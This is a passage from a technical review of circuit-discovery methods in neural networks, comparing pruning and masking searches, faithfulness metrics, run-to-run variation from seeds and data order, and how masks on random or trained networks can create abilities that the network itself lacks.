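In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extended Hamblin and colleagues' method from single filters to AlexNet's 1,000 categories, each of which has its own output unit. For each category, they scored every connection by its activation times the slope of the category unit's activation, averaged over pictures. Four pictures per category were enough for a stable ranking. They then set the lowest-scoring connections to zero, first in the fully connected layers at the end of the network, then in the convolutional layers.

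Circuit substitution accuracy (CSA) determines when to stop pruning. The full network runs on a picture, and the activation of one category unit is replaced with the value that the pruned path computes. The other 999 category units are left intact, and the network's label is the category with the highest activation. For a crocodile path, CSA is the share of crocodile pictures that the network labels "crocodile", minus a correction for other pictures that it gives the same label. Because of this correction, a path that always led to the label "crocodile" would gain nothing.

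Pruning may raise or lower the category unit's activation on every picture, so Andrade and Konkle add a trainable bias to the unit and choose the value that maximises CSA. They prune the fully connected layers until CSA falls below a threshold, then do the same for the convolutional layers. They use 20 pictures from each category for this and test the finished paths on 30 new ones.

On the new pictures, the paths had an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network, and kept about half of the connections. Their average sparsity was 45.3%. Sparsity usually means the share removed, but Hamblin and colleagues use it for the share of kernels kept, so the figure could mean that the paths keep either 55% or 45% of the connections.

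A second abstract on the same project gives very different numbers. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) reports that the median category needs 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned CSA.

| Abstract | Score relative to the unpruned network | Connections kept | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrade and Konkle | 90.9% | About half | Mean |
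| Andrade and colleagues | 85% | 5.0% | Median |
| Andrade and colleagues, highest score | 188.0% | 13.3% | Median |

The difference between a mean and a median can't account for this. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. The standard deviation of the sparsity in the first abstract was 16.2 points, so the median path in that abstract must keep at least 29% of the connections.

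The lower target explains only a little. In the second abstract, the typical score with 13.3% of the connections left is still far above the unpruned score, so it should fall to 91% somewhere between 13.3% and 5.0% of the connections.

The procedure is therefore probably the main cause of the discrepancy. The first abstract describes pruning in two stages, each of which stops when the score falls below the threshold. A brief dip below the threshold would end a stage too early and leave a large path. The second abstract describes pruning to a specified sparsity and doesn't mention the two stages, the fitted bias or a test on new pictures. Neither abstract explains the discrepancy, so the 5.0% shouldn't be combined with the 90.9%.

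### Why removing parts can raise the score

The typical category's score peaked at nearly twice its original value, after about 87% of its connections had been removed. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. Removing a connection that inhibits a category's unit, such as the one for crocodile, makes that unit more active.

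Their scoring method makes such a rise likely. A connection that lowers the category unit's activation has a negative score, at least as the first abstract describes the scoring. Pruning starts with the lowest scores, so it removes the strongest inhibition first. Hamblin and colleagues take absolute values instead, so their method ranks a strongly inhibiting kernel as highly as a strongly exciting one.

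Part of the rise may also come from the test. A more active crocodile unit will more often have the highest activation of the 1,000 units, whether or not the picture shows a crocodile. Suppose the network labels 19 of 20 crocodile pictures and 2% of the 19,980 others "crocodile". If CSA corrects for false alarms by subtracting the share of other pictures labelled "crocodile", it is 95% − 2% = 93%, even though about 400 of the 419 pictures labelled "crocodile" show something else.

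Whatever the cause, a score of 188% counts against the path's faithfulness. The unpruned network misses some crocodiles because other evidence outweighs the evidence for a crocodile. The connections that carry this other evidence are part of how the network classifies images, and a path without them gives different answers. A score of 188% is also further from the unpruned network's 100% than 20% is. Such a path is a worse description of how the network recognises crocodiles, though it may be a better crocodile detector and shows that the network's weights can support one.

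A small path can misrepresent the network by leaving out inhibition, or by including it without the excitation that normally balances it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD because it can penalize a method for correctly identifying inhibiting parts. These parts may rank near the top by absolute score. Small paths then contain strong inhibition, so their *f* is low and the method gets a poor CMD.

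### Edge masks in GPT-2

Bhaskar and colleagues compared their learned edge masks with ACDC and EAP at a range of path sizes in GPT-2 small. The tasks were to choose the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, to choose "he" or "she", and to continue "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a number above 43.

When all the name sentences had the same form, the learned masks had only a slight advantage, and only at high sparsity. With 30 sentence forms, their advantage was large. A learned path with 98.8% of the edges removed was as faithful as an ACDC path with 96.8% removed, which had about 2.65 times as many edges. The table compares the methods at 96.6% sparsity. Lower KL divergence means closer agreement with the full model.

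| Method | KL, 200 examples | KL, 400 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Learned edge masks | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

At this size, the ACDC path matches the model less closely than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a KL divergence of 0.69. Using more examples didn't improve EAP, probably because its main error comes from estimating each edge's effect separately.

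The learned paths are also less accurate when they are small enough to read. Bhaskar and colleagues drew a pronoun path with 99.79% of the edges removed. It chose the right pronoun in 55% of the sentences and gave the same answer as the full model in 64%. Their paths that matched the full model more closely had too many edges to fit in a figure.

They also removed single edges from the path and from the full model to check whether edges that matter in the path matter in the model. Edges with a large effect in the model also had a large effect in the path. A few other edges had a small effect in the path but none in the model, perhaps because the full model has backups that the path lacks.

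### Compiled models and Code Llama

A search can be tested directly by running it on a network whose circuit is already known. The compiler Tracr produces such networks by turning a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Bhaskar and colleagues used it to build a two-layer model that computes the fraction of *x*'s up to each position in a list, and a three-layer model that reverses a list. Their search recovered both circuits exactly.

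This shows that the method can find the right answer when there is one, but it took some tuning. In the list-reversing model, the search tended to remove too many or too few edges until the researchers used twice as many steps as for GPT-2 and adjusted the penalty. Researchers don't know the right circuit in an ordinary model, so they can't tell when the settings are correct. Compiled models are also much tidier than trained ones, and are less likely to have backups or to use one part for several jobs.

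One study searched CodeLlama-13B for the edges it uses to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", once using prompts with an instruction and once using prompts with three solved examples.

| Prompt | Edges kept, of 3,872,820 | Full model's accuracy | Path's accuracy | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

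The paths remove more than 99.96% of the edges and lose less than three points of accuracy, but their answers differ from the model's on about one expression in ten. If the path and the model always answer "True" or "False", one of them must be right whenever they disagree. With the instruction, the model alone would then be right on about 6.4% of the expressions, and the path alone on 3.6%. These partly cancel out, so accuracy falls by much less than the share of answers that change.

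The two paths share 653 edges, an overlap of 35%. Each is also about 75% accurate on the other's prompts. Even with so few edges to examine, Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only a fragment, in which two attention heads seem to combine an operation such as "or" with the values on either side of it. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

### Models trained with few weights

A small path is easier to find if the network already has few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then freeze each model and search for a path for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

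The mask removes nodes, such as single neurons and attention channels, by fixing each one at its average activation over the training text. Gao and colleagues prune until the task loss reaches a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They then count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. When they varied the target, the paths in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model when both were trained on Python code to the same loss.

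One path for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then attends to the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing the paths severely damaged the full models' performance on the tasks, so the paths were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the factor of 16 comes from counting edges rather than nodes. In a dense model, almost every pair of nodes that can connect has a nonzero weight between them, so even a path with the same number of nodes would have many more edges. A mask on edges might also have removed many of the dense model's connections. The two counts can differ widely. Paths in Zhang's pruned image models have up to nine times fewer weights but slightly more nodes.

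After making the mask binary, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the model's final scores to lower the loss, but they say it's unclear whether this is justified in principle. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability.

We can also infer little from the 16-fold difference about the paths in an existing dense model, because the sparse model is a different network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention in GPT-2 sparse by further training and compares the important heads before and after. They overlap more than they would by chance, but only to a limited extent, and the paper concludes that the sparse model is not simply a pruned version of the dense one.

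Some mechanisms may still carry over from sparse models to dense ones. Gao and colleagues worked out from the path for counting nested brackets that the sparse model averages over the text so far. They predicted that a long list would therefore make it choose the wrong closing bracket. The sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

### Weight masks and edge masks in speech models

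The same path can look very different depending on whether the mask is on weights or on edges. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) compared masking only weights with masking both weights and edges in HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn recorded speech into activations. These models don't produce labels, so a small added layer turns the activations into an answer.

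DiscoGP draws binary masks at random and minimises the sum of three terms: the path's loss on the task, a term that is low when everything outside the path performs at chance, and the size of the masks. The second term discourages the search from leaving out components that could also do the task.

The table shows accuracy on new recordings for five of the tasks, with HuBERT first and Wav2Vec 2.0 second. In the last column, the search used both masks on a model with random weights.

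| Task | Full model | Weight mask | Weight and edge masks | Both masks, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 79.8% / 55.3% | 84.9% / 88.4% | 89.2% / 85.6% | 77.3% / 74.3% |
| Consonants | 78.2% / 48.1% | 83.4% / 80.8% | 79.4% / 81.2% | 57.4% / 57.6% |
| Keywords | 97.8% / 89.8% | 89.2% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 94.1% | 79.7% / 78.1% |
| Emotions | 63.4% / 59.6% | 62.8% / 63.0% | 63.5% / 64.0% | 58.4% / 58.5% |
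| Faked speech | 95.0% / 92.0% | 93.0% / 89.0% | 96.0% / 88.7% | 89.0% / 89.0% |

The weight masks kept between 0.6% and 7.6% of the weights but left every edge in place. Adding edge masks removed at least 93% of the edges, yet accuracy rose in six of the ten comparisons and fell by no more than about four points in the other four. A weight mask can therefore be extremely sparse and still leave the connections between a model's parts almost unrestricted, so a diagram of those connections requires an edge mask as well.

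Many of the paths were more accurate than the full model, with the largest gains, around 30 points, on vowels and consonants in Wav2Vec 2.0. Wei and colleagues suggest that the search acts as extra training, or that the mask removes weights that overfit. The last column supports the first explanation, because on both tasks a masked model with random weights did better than the full, trained Wav2Vec 2.0. Among masked models, pretraining still helped by about 11 points on vowels and 24 on consonants, but it gave Wav2Vec 2.0 no advantage on faked speech.

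### Comparing two paths fairly

Comparisons of path size should count the same parts. "99.97% sparse" refers to edges in CodeLlama and "15% of the model" refers to nodes in DeiT-III, so these figures don't show which path is smaller. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes how MIB converts nodes and neurons into edge counts. Keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping some of its neurons counts as keeping the same fraction of those edges. For example, keeping 192 of the 768 neurons in a node with 100 outgoing edges counts as keeping 25 edges.

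The choice of parts affects how much two circuits seem to overlap, as well as how large they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from dense and sparse transformers trained to choose the next step in a logical proof. The overlap between a dense and a sparse model was high when they compared the top ten attention heads, but low when they compared groups of connections. Even the overlap in heads fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random instead of by a fixed rule.

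The ablations must also match in more than whether they use zeros, averages or values from another input. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including whether to ablate nodes or edges and whether to ablate at every token or only some. No two of the earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

Path sizes are comparable only when the paths are equally faithful to the full network. Researchers can trim every path to the same level of faithfulness, as Zhang did for image classes, or compare the whole curves of faithfulness against size. Matching paths on accuracy isn't enough, because an accurate path may not be faithful.

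Finally, the scores should come from inputs that were not used to run the search or choose its settings. This matters more when researchers tune heavily, because every extra run is another chance to fit the particular examples. Gao and colleagues, for example, ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task to find good settings. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for this reason, and for the name task it contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

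## How does the starting point of the search change the path?

Two searches with the same frozen network, examples and sparsity penalty can return different paths. Researchers often attribute this to initialisation, but that can mean either the starting mask (the value of every mask logit before the first step) or the random seed (a number that fixes all the random choices a program makes). People also use the word loosely for the order of the examples and for the schedule on which the sparsity penalty rises.

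Seeds cause the most confusion because they control different things in different programs. In Zhang's search for image classes, changing the seed slightly changes the starting mask. In a search that draws its masks at random, the seed also affects which parts of the network are kept at each step. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* ranks edges instead of training a mask, so its seed only determines which 500 sentence pairs the search uses. Two studies can therefore both report that their paths are stable across seeds even though they tested quite different things.

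### How a small head start decides

In the three-unit network from earlier, units A and B are interchangeable, so the straight-through method computes the same slope for both at every step. Their mask logits therefore never become equal if they start at different values.

Suppose λ is 0.2, the cut-off is zero, A starts at 0.51, and B and C start at 0.50. All three logits fall. C reaches the cut-off first and B second, which leaves A alone with a logit of 0.01. A's estimated value is now 0.18, just under the penalty, so its logit keeps falling until A drops out too. With no units left, A's estimated value jumps to 0.62, and A comes back at the next step. B's logit rises by the same amount but is still 0.01 lower, so if the steps are small, B stays out. From then on, the mask keeps A at about 24 of every 25 steps and never keeps B. If B had started at 0.51 instead of A, the path would be B.

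When the search draws masks at random, A and B can start out exactly equal. Suppose C is gone, λ is 0.3, and p_B is the probability of keeping B. Removing A raises the loss by 0.086 if B is there and by 0.386 if it isn't, so on average

value of A = 0.386 − 0.300 · p_B

and the same holds for B with p_A. When both probabilities are 0.29, each unit is worth about as much as the penalty, and neither probability has a reason to change. But suppose a few chance draws move p_A to 0.35 and p_B to 0.25. A is now worth 0.311 and B only 0.281, so A's probability goes up and B's goes down, which widens the difference further. The noise decides which unit gets ahead, and the loss then does the rest.

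The starting mask can also change the size of the path. Suppose the penalty is λ = 0.09 and the search adds or removes one unit at a time whenever this lowers the objective. If it starts with all three units, removing C would raise the loss least, but still by 0.112, which is more than λ, so the search keeps all three. If it starts with no units, it adds A or B, which lowers the loss by 0.386. Adding the other would then lower the loss by only 0.086, which is less than λ, and adding C would not lower it at all, so the search stops at one unit. The same happens for any penalty between 0.086 and 0.112.

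### Starting values and schedules in practice

How long the starting value matters depends on the size of the steps. The last column of the table assumes that a logit moves in the same direction at every step, in which case the Adam optimiser moves it by roughly the step size each time.

| Search | Starting mask logit | Cut-off | Step size | Fewest steps to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallya and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | About 50 |
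| Zhang | 0.5, with random differences of about 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 at first | About 50 |
| Lepori and colleagues | 0.1, 0.05, 0 or −0.05 | 0 | 0.01 or 0.0001 | From 0.05, about 5 or 500 |

Zhang's random differences are no larger than a single early step, so they give one node at most a slight lead over another. Zhang cuts the step size to a fifth after 15 of the 45 passes through the data and again after 30, so decisions get harder to reverse as the search goes on. Moving a logit from 0.5 to zero takes about 50 steps at the beginning and about 1,250 at the end. Zhang also keeps every logit between −1 and 1, which stops any node from moving too far from the cut-off.

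In Lepori and colleagues' search, a weight whose logit barely moves stays in the path if the search started at 0.05 and drops out if it started at −0.05. A negative start should therefore produce smaller paths, but Lepori and colleagues don't report how the starting value affected size. They took the penalty and the final sharpness of the mask from Savarese and colleagues, but chose the starting value, the step size and the layer at which to begin masking separately for each network and task. So two of their paths may differ in size partly because their searches started differently.

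In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, the penalty schedule probably matters more than the starting mask. The step size for the mask is 0.2, 4,000 times the step size for the final layer, so a mask logit could fall from 3 to 0 in 15 steps. The penalty begins to rise a quarter of the way through training, so the logits have plenty of time before then to move away from their starting values, guided only by the task. Cao and colleagues say they introduced the schedule to improve the search, but they don't compare it with a constant penalty.

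These studies state their settings fairly precisely, but none measures how the starting mask affects the final sparsity. The best evidence on starting points comes from running one search many times.

### One hundred searches in one model

In February 2026, a researcher replicated Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers and tested how much the paths varied from run to run. The task used a simplified version of the sentence about John and Mary. The model reads a prompt such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" and must choose between "him" and "her". The right answer refers to the first person named, so here it is "her".

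The search used only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer on every such prompt:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. For "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on the opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must mostly rely on something like the first rule.

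The researcher ran the search 100 times, changing the random starting mask and the data order each time. In 77 runs, the path reached the target cross-entropy of below 0.15 on the training task. Many of these paths gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. A score near zero means that the path reliably applies the second rule, because a path that had only lost some ability would drift towards 50%, the score for guessing. Other runs with identical settings found paths that got the same prompts right.

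The model was the same every time, so the difference between these paths comes from the search. The starting mask and the data order changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The search also used zero ablation. The researcher chose it because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that it made them less faithful.

The share of bad paths is also less certain than you would expect from 100 runs. The researcher tuned the search once for each model and task, then used the best settings for all 100 runs. Those settings might happen to favour one rule, which would bias all the runs the same way. This concern arose because, when the search held LayerNorm's scaling at the full model's values, the paths did better on same-gender prompts in this model but worse in a smaller one. Settings that happened to suit only one of the models could explain the difference.

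### Three searches that agreed

Punzo and colleagues found much more stable paths in their animacy study. They repeated the search with three samples of sentence pairs in each of four language models. Within each model, all three circuits reached the same faithfulness at the same size, and their overlap was between 0.8 and 1.0.

The method probably explains much of the difference. A ranking scores each edge separately and has no starting mask. If two edges can replace each other, as A and B can, they get the same score, and the ranking keeps both or drops both. The high overlap therefore shows that 500 pairs are enough to estimate the scores well, but the model may still have other paths that would work.

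The three samples also came from the same sentence template, as in "The bridge was inspected by the". If two rules fit every sentence of that form, they fit all three samples, and repeating the search can't distinguish them. The pronoun paths could have had the same problem. If every run had found the second rule, the paths might have overlapped heavily, but all of them would have been wrong about the model.

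Another possible explanation is the size of the parts. Punzo and colleagues rank edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, while the pronoun search masks much smaller nodes. A network is more likely to have a spare for one small part than for a whole attention head. But the results from Lepori and colleagues, who mask single weights, show that small parts don't always make paths unstable. They trained a ResNet-50 to find the odd one out among four pictures. To do so, it had to check whether one shape was inside another and how many shapes there were. They then ran the search three times for each skill:

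| Skill | Weights kept, of 19.4 million | Overlap of the three paths, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | 5.2 to 5.3 million | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Number | 2.7 to 3.1 million | 0.13 to 0.52 |

Both rows use the same network, method and number of runs, so stability must also depend on something else. It could depend on the skill, if the network has many interchangeable ways to count shapes but only one way to tell that a shape is inside another. It could also depend on the search settings, which Lepori and colleagues chose separately for each skill. For instance, with a small step size and a shared starting value, many weights might stay where they began, which would raise the overlap.

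Their masks start with every logit at the same value and use no random draws, so the three runs presumably differ only in the order of the examples. Even so, path sizes can vary widely. In one small BERT model, three searches for the part that detects a singular subject kept about 60,000, 840,000 and 620,000 of 12.8 million weights. In another copy trained on the same task, the three paths had between 8,514 and 8,613 weights. Both copies started from pretrained weights, which Lepori and colleagues say seem to make the search more robust to the seed. They were comparing how accurately the paths perform, so a search can apparently return paths that behave consistently but differ in size by a factor of 14.

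The number of runs also matters. If a search finds a different path one time in five, three runs have a 51% chance of missing it. Three matching results are better evidence against an even split between two paths, since all three would agree only a quarter of the time. If the search used on the animacy models had been one that selects among alternative paths, a rare path could easily have gone unnoticed.

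### Showing the pictures in a different order

Zhang varied the starting mask and the order of the training pictures separately, comparing paths in two models. One was DeiT-III, the vision transformer described earlier, and the other was a version with 90% of its weights removed and the rest retrained to imitate the original. Normally Zhang shuffled the pictures once and kept that order. In the alternative, each pass through the data showed all the pictures of the class first, then all the others.

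Across 20 classes, the pruned model's paths held a larger share of the nodes than the original model's, by 1.46 percentage points when the pictures were shuffled and 6.1 points when they were sorted. Most of this change came from the original model. Before Zhang matched the paths for faithfulness, sorting the pictures reduced the original model's paths from 15.6% of the nodes to 11.9%, and their agreement with the model fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.4%. The pruned model's paths hardly changed.

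A likely reason is that sorted pictures push the mask in opposite directions. While the search runs only on alligators, it can reduce the loss by removing nodes that lower the "alligator" score. Once it runs only on other pictures, it needs to restore those nodes. The final mask may then depend on how quickly each model's mask logits respond to these changes.

On six of the classes, Zhang also repeated the search with a new starting mask and with a second shuffled order.

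| Order of the pictures | Starting mask | Extra nodes in the pruned model's paths, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by class | First seed | 7.8 |
| Sorted by class | New seed | 7.3 |
| Shuffled | First seed | 2.1 |
| Shuffled, second order | First seed | 2.3 |

If Zhang had used only the sorted order and repeated it with new seeds, every run would have given more than 7 points. The results would have been consistent but the wrong size, because every run shared the setting that caused the error. Two random orders give similar results, so the error comes from sorting the pictures by class rather than from reordering them in general.

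The order of the pictures also affected other conclusions. With sorted pictures, the nodes that appear in at least 90% of the class paths made up 1.09% of the original model and 3.54% of the pruned one, so pruning appeared to triple the portion that classes share. With shuffled pictures and all 100 classes, the figures were 2.66% and 3.11%. The correlation between a class's path size and the accuracy it loses under pruning was also weaker with sorted pictures. For the model pruned by removing the smallest weights, the correlation after controlling for other factors was 0.50 with shuffled pictures and 0.20 with sorted ones.

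### What to report about repeated runs

Researchers who repeat a search should report exactly what changed between runs, and should vary the starting mask and the data order separately if they want to attribute differences to one of them. They should also retune the settings for some of the searches, because 100 runs can all share one lucky or unlucky choice of settings, as the pronoun experiment shows. Three runs are too few to reliably detect an uncommon result. A researcher needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a path that turns up one time in five. The report should include the runs that failed to reach the target, such as the 23 in the pronoun experiment, and the size of every path as well as the average.

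Two of Zhang's searches with the same picture order found paths of similar size with an overlap of 0.65. Two random sets that each held 15% of the nodes would overlap by only about 0.08, so the search finds many of the same nodes each time. Two runs with identical settings still differ on roughly 3% of the nodes, because calculations on graphics processors aren't exactly repeatable. For paths of this size, that alone would lower the overlap to about 0.82, so the practical maximum is well below 1. An overlap of 0.65 still leaves thousands of nodes that are in one path and not the other. Zhang therefore compares the sizes of paths and the share of nodes they have in common, and draws no conclusions from which particular nodes a path contains.

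Overlap can't show whether a path follows the same rule as the network, so the researcher also needs to test each run's path on new inputs and compare its answers with the full network's. These inputs must differ from the training examples in a way that makes the possible rules give different answers. More opposite-gender prompts would not have helped the researcher distinguish the two pronoun rules, because both rules give the right answer on all of them.

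## Does the path belong to the network or to the search?

In the pronoun experiment, many of the 77 successful paths followed a rule that the full model can't have been using. Every weight in these paths came from the model, but the search had combined the weights into something new. The same could be true of any learned path, because choosing which weights to delete is a form of training. A path that recognises crocodiles may owe that ability to the search rather than to the network.

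To measure how much a search achieves on its own, researchers can run it on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any ability it shows under a mask must come from the choice of mask.

### Masks on untrained networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that removing a weight can have the same effect as training it. They trained small image networks, removed the weights that ended up smallest, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. The networks usually did better with the removed weights fixed at zero than at their random starting values. Zhou and colleagues suspected that training had already been moving many of these weights towards zero, and that removing them completed the move. To check, they set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise left it at its starting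 value. This worked as well as ordinary pruning when they removed few weights, and better when they removed many.

If deleting weights is a kind of training, applying a mask should be able to improve an untrained network without any change to the remaining weights. Zhou and colleagues first trained a copy of each network and made a mask that kept the weights that had ended up large without changing sign. They applied this mask to the network's original random weights. They then trained masks directly by learning a probability of keeping each weight and sampling the mask from those probabilities. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

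| Network and pictures | Mask from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask, weights rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

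Zhou and colleagues rescaled the weights that remained in each layer, multiplying them by the layer's total number of weights divided by the number kept. With this rescaling, choosing which random weights to delete worked as well on handwritten digits as training all the weights.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) reports similar results on ImageNet. The search gives every weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring 30% in each layer and updates the scores with the straight-through trick. In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, it found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of the pictures correctly. A ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights reaches the same accuracy after ordinary training. Training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%.

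They argue that a wide enough random network must contain good subnetworks. If *q* is the probability that any one subnetwork happens to work well, and *S* is the number of subnetworks, then

chance that none works ≈ (1 − q)^S

The probability *q* is extremely small, but *S* grows so fast with the width of the network that the result approaches zero. (The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights.) The experiments fit this argument. Accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Widening the network while keeping the same number of weights in the mask also raised accuracy, because the search had more weights to choose from.

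A sparse mask gives a search less freedom, but still plenty in a large model. Specifying which half of the weights to keep takes about 1 bit per weight, and specifying which 1% to keep takes about 0.08 bits per weight. For a model with a billion weights, the 1% mask still takes about 80 million bits, far more than are needed to specify which pictures in a dataset show crocodiles.

Masking can also produce a working language model from random weights. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model by reusing one set of random weights in every layer, with a different mask for each layer. On two standard benchmarks, it scored 29.45 and 17.29 BLEU, a measure of agreement with human translations. With fixed pretrained word embeddings, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, which is 98% and 92% of what fully trained transformers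 achieve. Concept searches in language models usually keep the trained embeddings too, so a good score may depend little on what the later layers have learned.

### How this differs from lottery tickets

These results differ from the lottery ticket hypothesis. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found that an untrained network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained separately. To find a winning ticket, Frankle and Carbin train the full network, remove its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and train again. A winning ticket is a good starting point for learning, and its weights change after the search selects it, whereas the weights of the masked random networks above are never trained.

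Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether their subnetworks were also winning tickets. After training, a subnetwork found in a randomly weighted ResNet-50 reached 73.6% on ImageNet, while a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size reached 73.5%. The search had found subnetworks that worked before any training, but they were no better than random ones as a starting point for training.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is therefore not relevant to someone studying a frozen network. The result that should worry them is that selection can produce an ability without changing the weights.

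### A nonsense task in a trained model

In a trained network, a search might still find a real path instead of building one. The researcher who ran the pronoun search 100 times tested this with a task that no model would have learned. In the ordinary version, the model has to continue a prompt such as "when Rita was at the store," with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one.

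The search used the pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, with zero ablation. It found a path for the nonsense task with about 30 nodes and a cross-entropy below 0.05, or about 95% probability on the right word. Reaching a similar loss on the ordinary task took about 10 nodes.

The nonsense path is three times as large, which is some evidence that the ordinary path uses something the model already has. But a 30-node circuit is still small. If a researcher reported a 30-node path with this accuracy for a sensible task, readers would have no reason to doubt it based on its size or accuracy.

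The search may not have invented the whole nonsense path, either. The model has to distinguish male from female names to choose pronouns, so the search could have reused that distinction and built only the link to "is" and "when". But with only ten names, the search could also have easily built the whole path from scratch. Choosing 30 nodes out of 10,000, for example, takes about 290 bits of information, far more than the ten bits needed to assign one of two words to each name.

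### Parts that change their job

A path for a real ability can still misrepresent how the model performs it. One of the pronoun paths used a single attention head. In the full model, this head locates the name by attending strongly to it. The path omits this step because the search removed all the nodes that determine where the head attends, so the head attends equally to every token. The path still works because the nodes that carry the head's content are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so averaging over all the tokens passes on little except the name.

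Other nodes changed what they responded to. The mask changes a node's inputs, though not its weights. Suppose a node receives a constant input of 1 and subtracts 1 if the name is female. In the full network, its activation is 1 for male names and 0 for female ones. If the mask sets the constant input to zero, the activation becomes 0 for male names and −1 for female ones. The researcher found a node that changed like this, from being positive on male names to being negative on female ones. Such a change may be harmless, because the activations for male and female names still differ by the same amount.

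Two further examples are more serious because nodes carried information in the path that they didn't carry in the full model. In a path for the two-name prompts, such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", one node's activation at the final word depended on whether the first name was female, and the node lowered the score of "him" accordingly. In the full model, its activation there didn't depend on the first name at all. In a path for predicting question marks, another node separated questions from statements, which it didn't do in the full model. This may happen because two of a node's inputs carry the same information with opposite signs and normally cancel out, so removing one exposes the other.

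LayerNorm also makes it easier to build a path because it amplifies the signals that remain, an effect that Zhang's limit is meant to prevent. When the researcher fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the paths needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Zhou and colleagues' rescaling deliberately does something similar to LayerNorm, and it improved the result in their six-layer network by 11 percentage points.

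### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

If accuracy can't separate the network's own paths from those the search created, faithfulness might. But the faithfulness score depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which chooses the name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. The original paper reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. That figure came from ablating nodes by replacing their activations with averages, treating each position in the sentence separately.

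Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they ablated edges instead of nodes. The median was well above 100% for edges at specific positions, which is how the original researchers had described the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated nodes, using values from other sentences instead of averages lowered the score. Ablating at every position instead of only some also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

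The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, and the path's preference is 3 and 1. Dividing the path's average preference by the model's gives a faithfulness of 98%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. In the real circuit, some sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit came close to the model on average but not on many individual sentences, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

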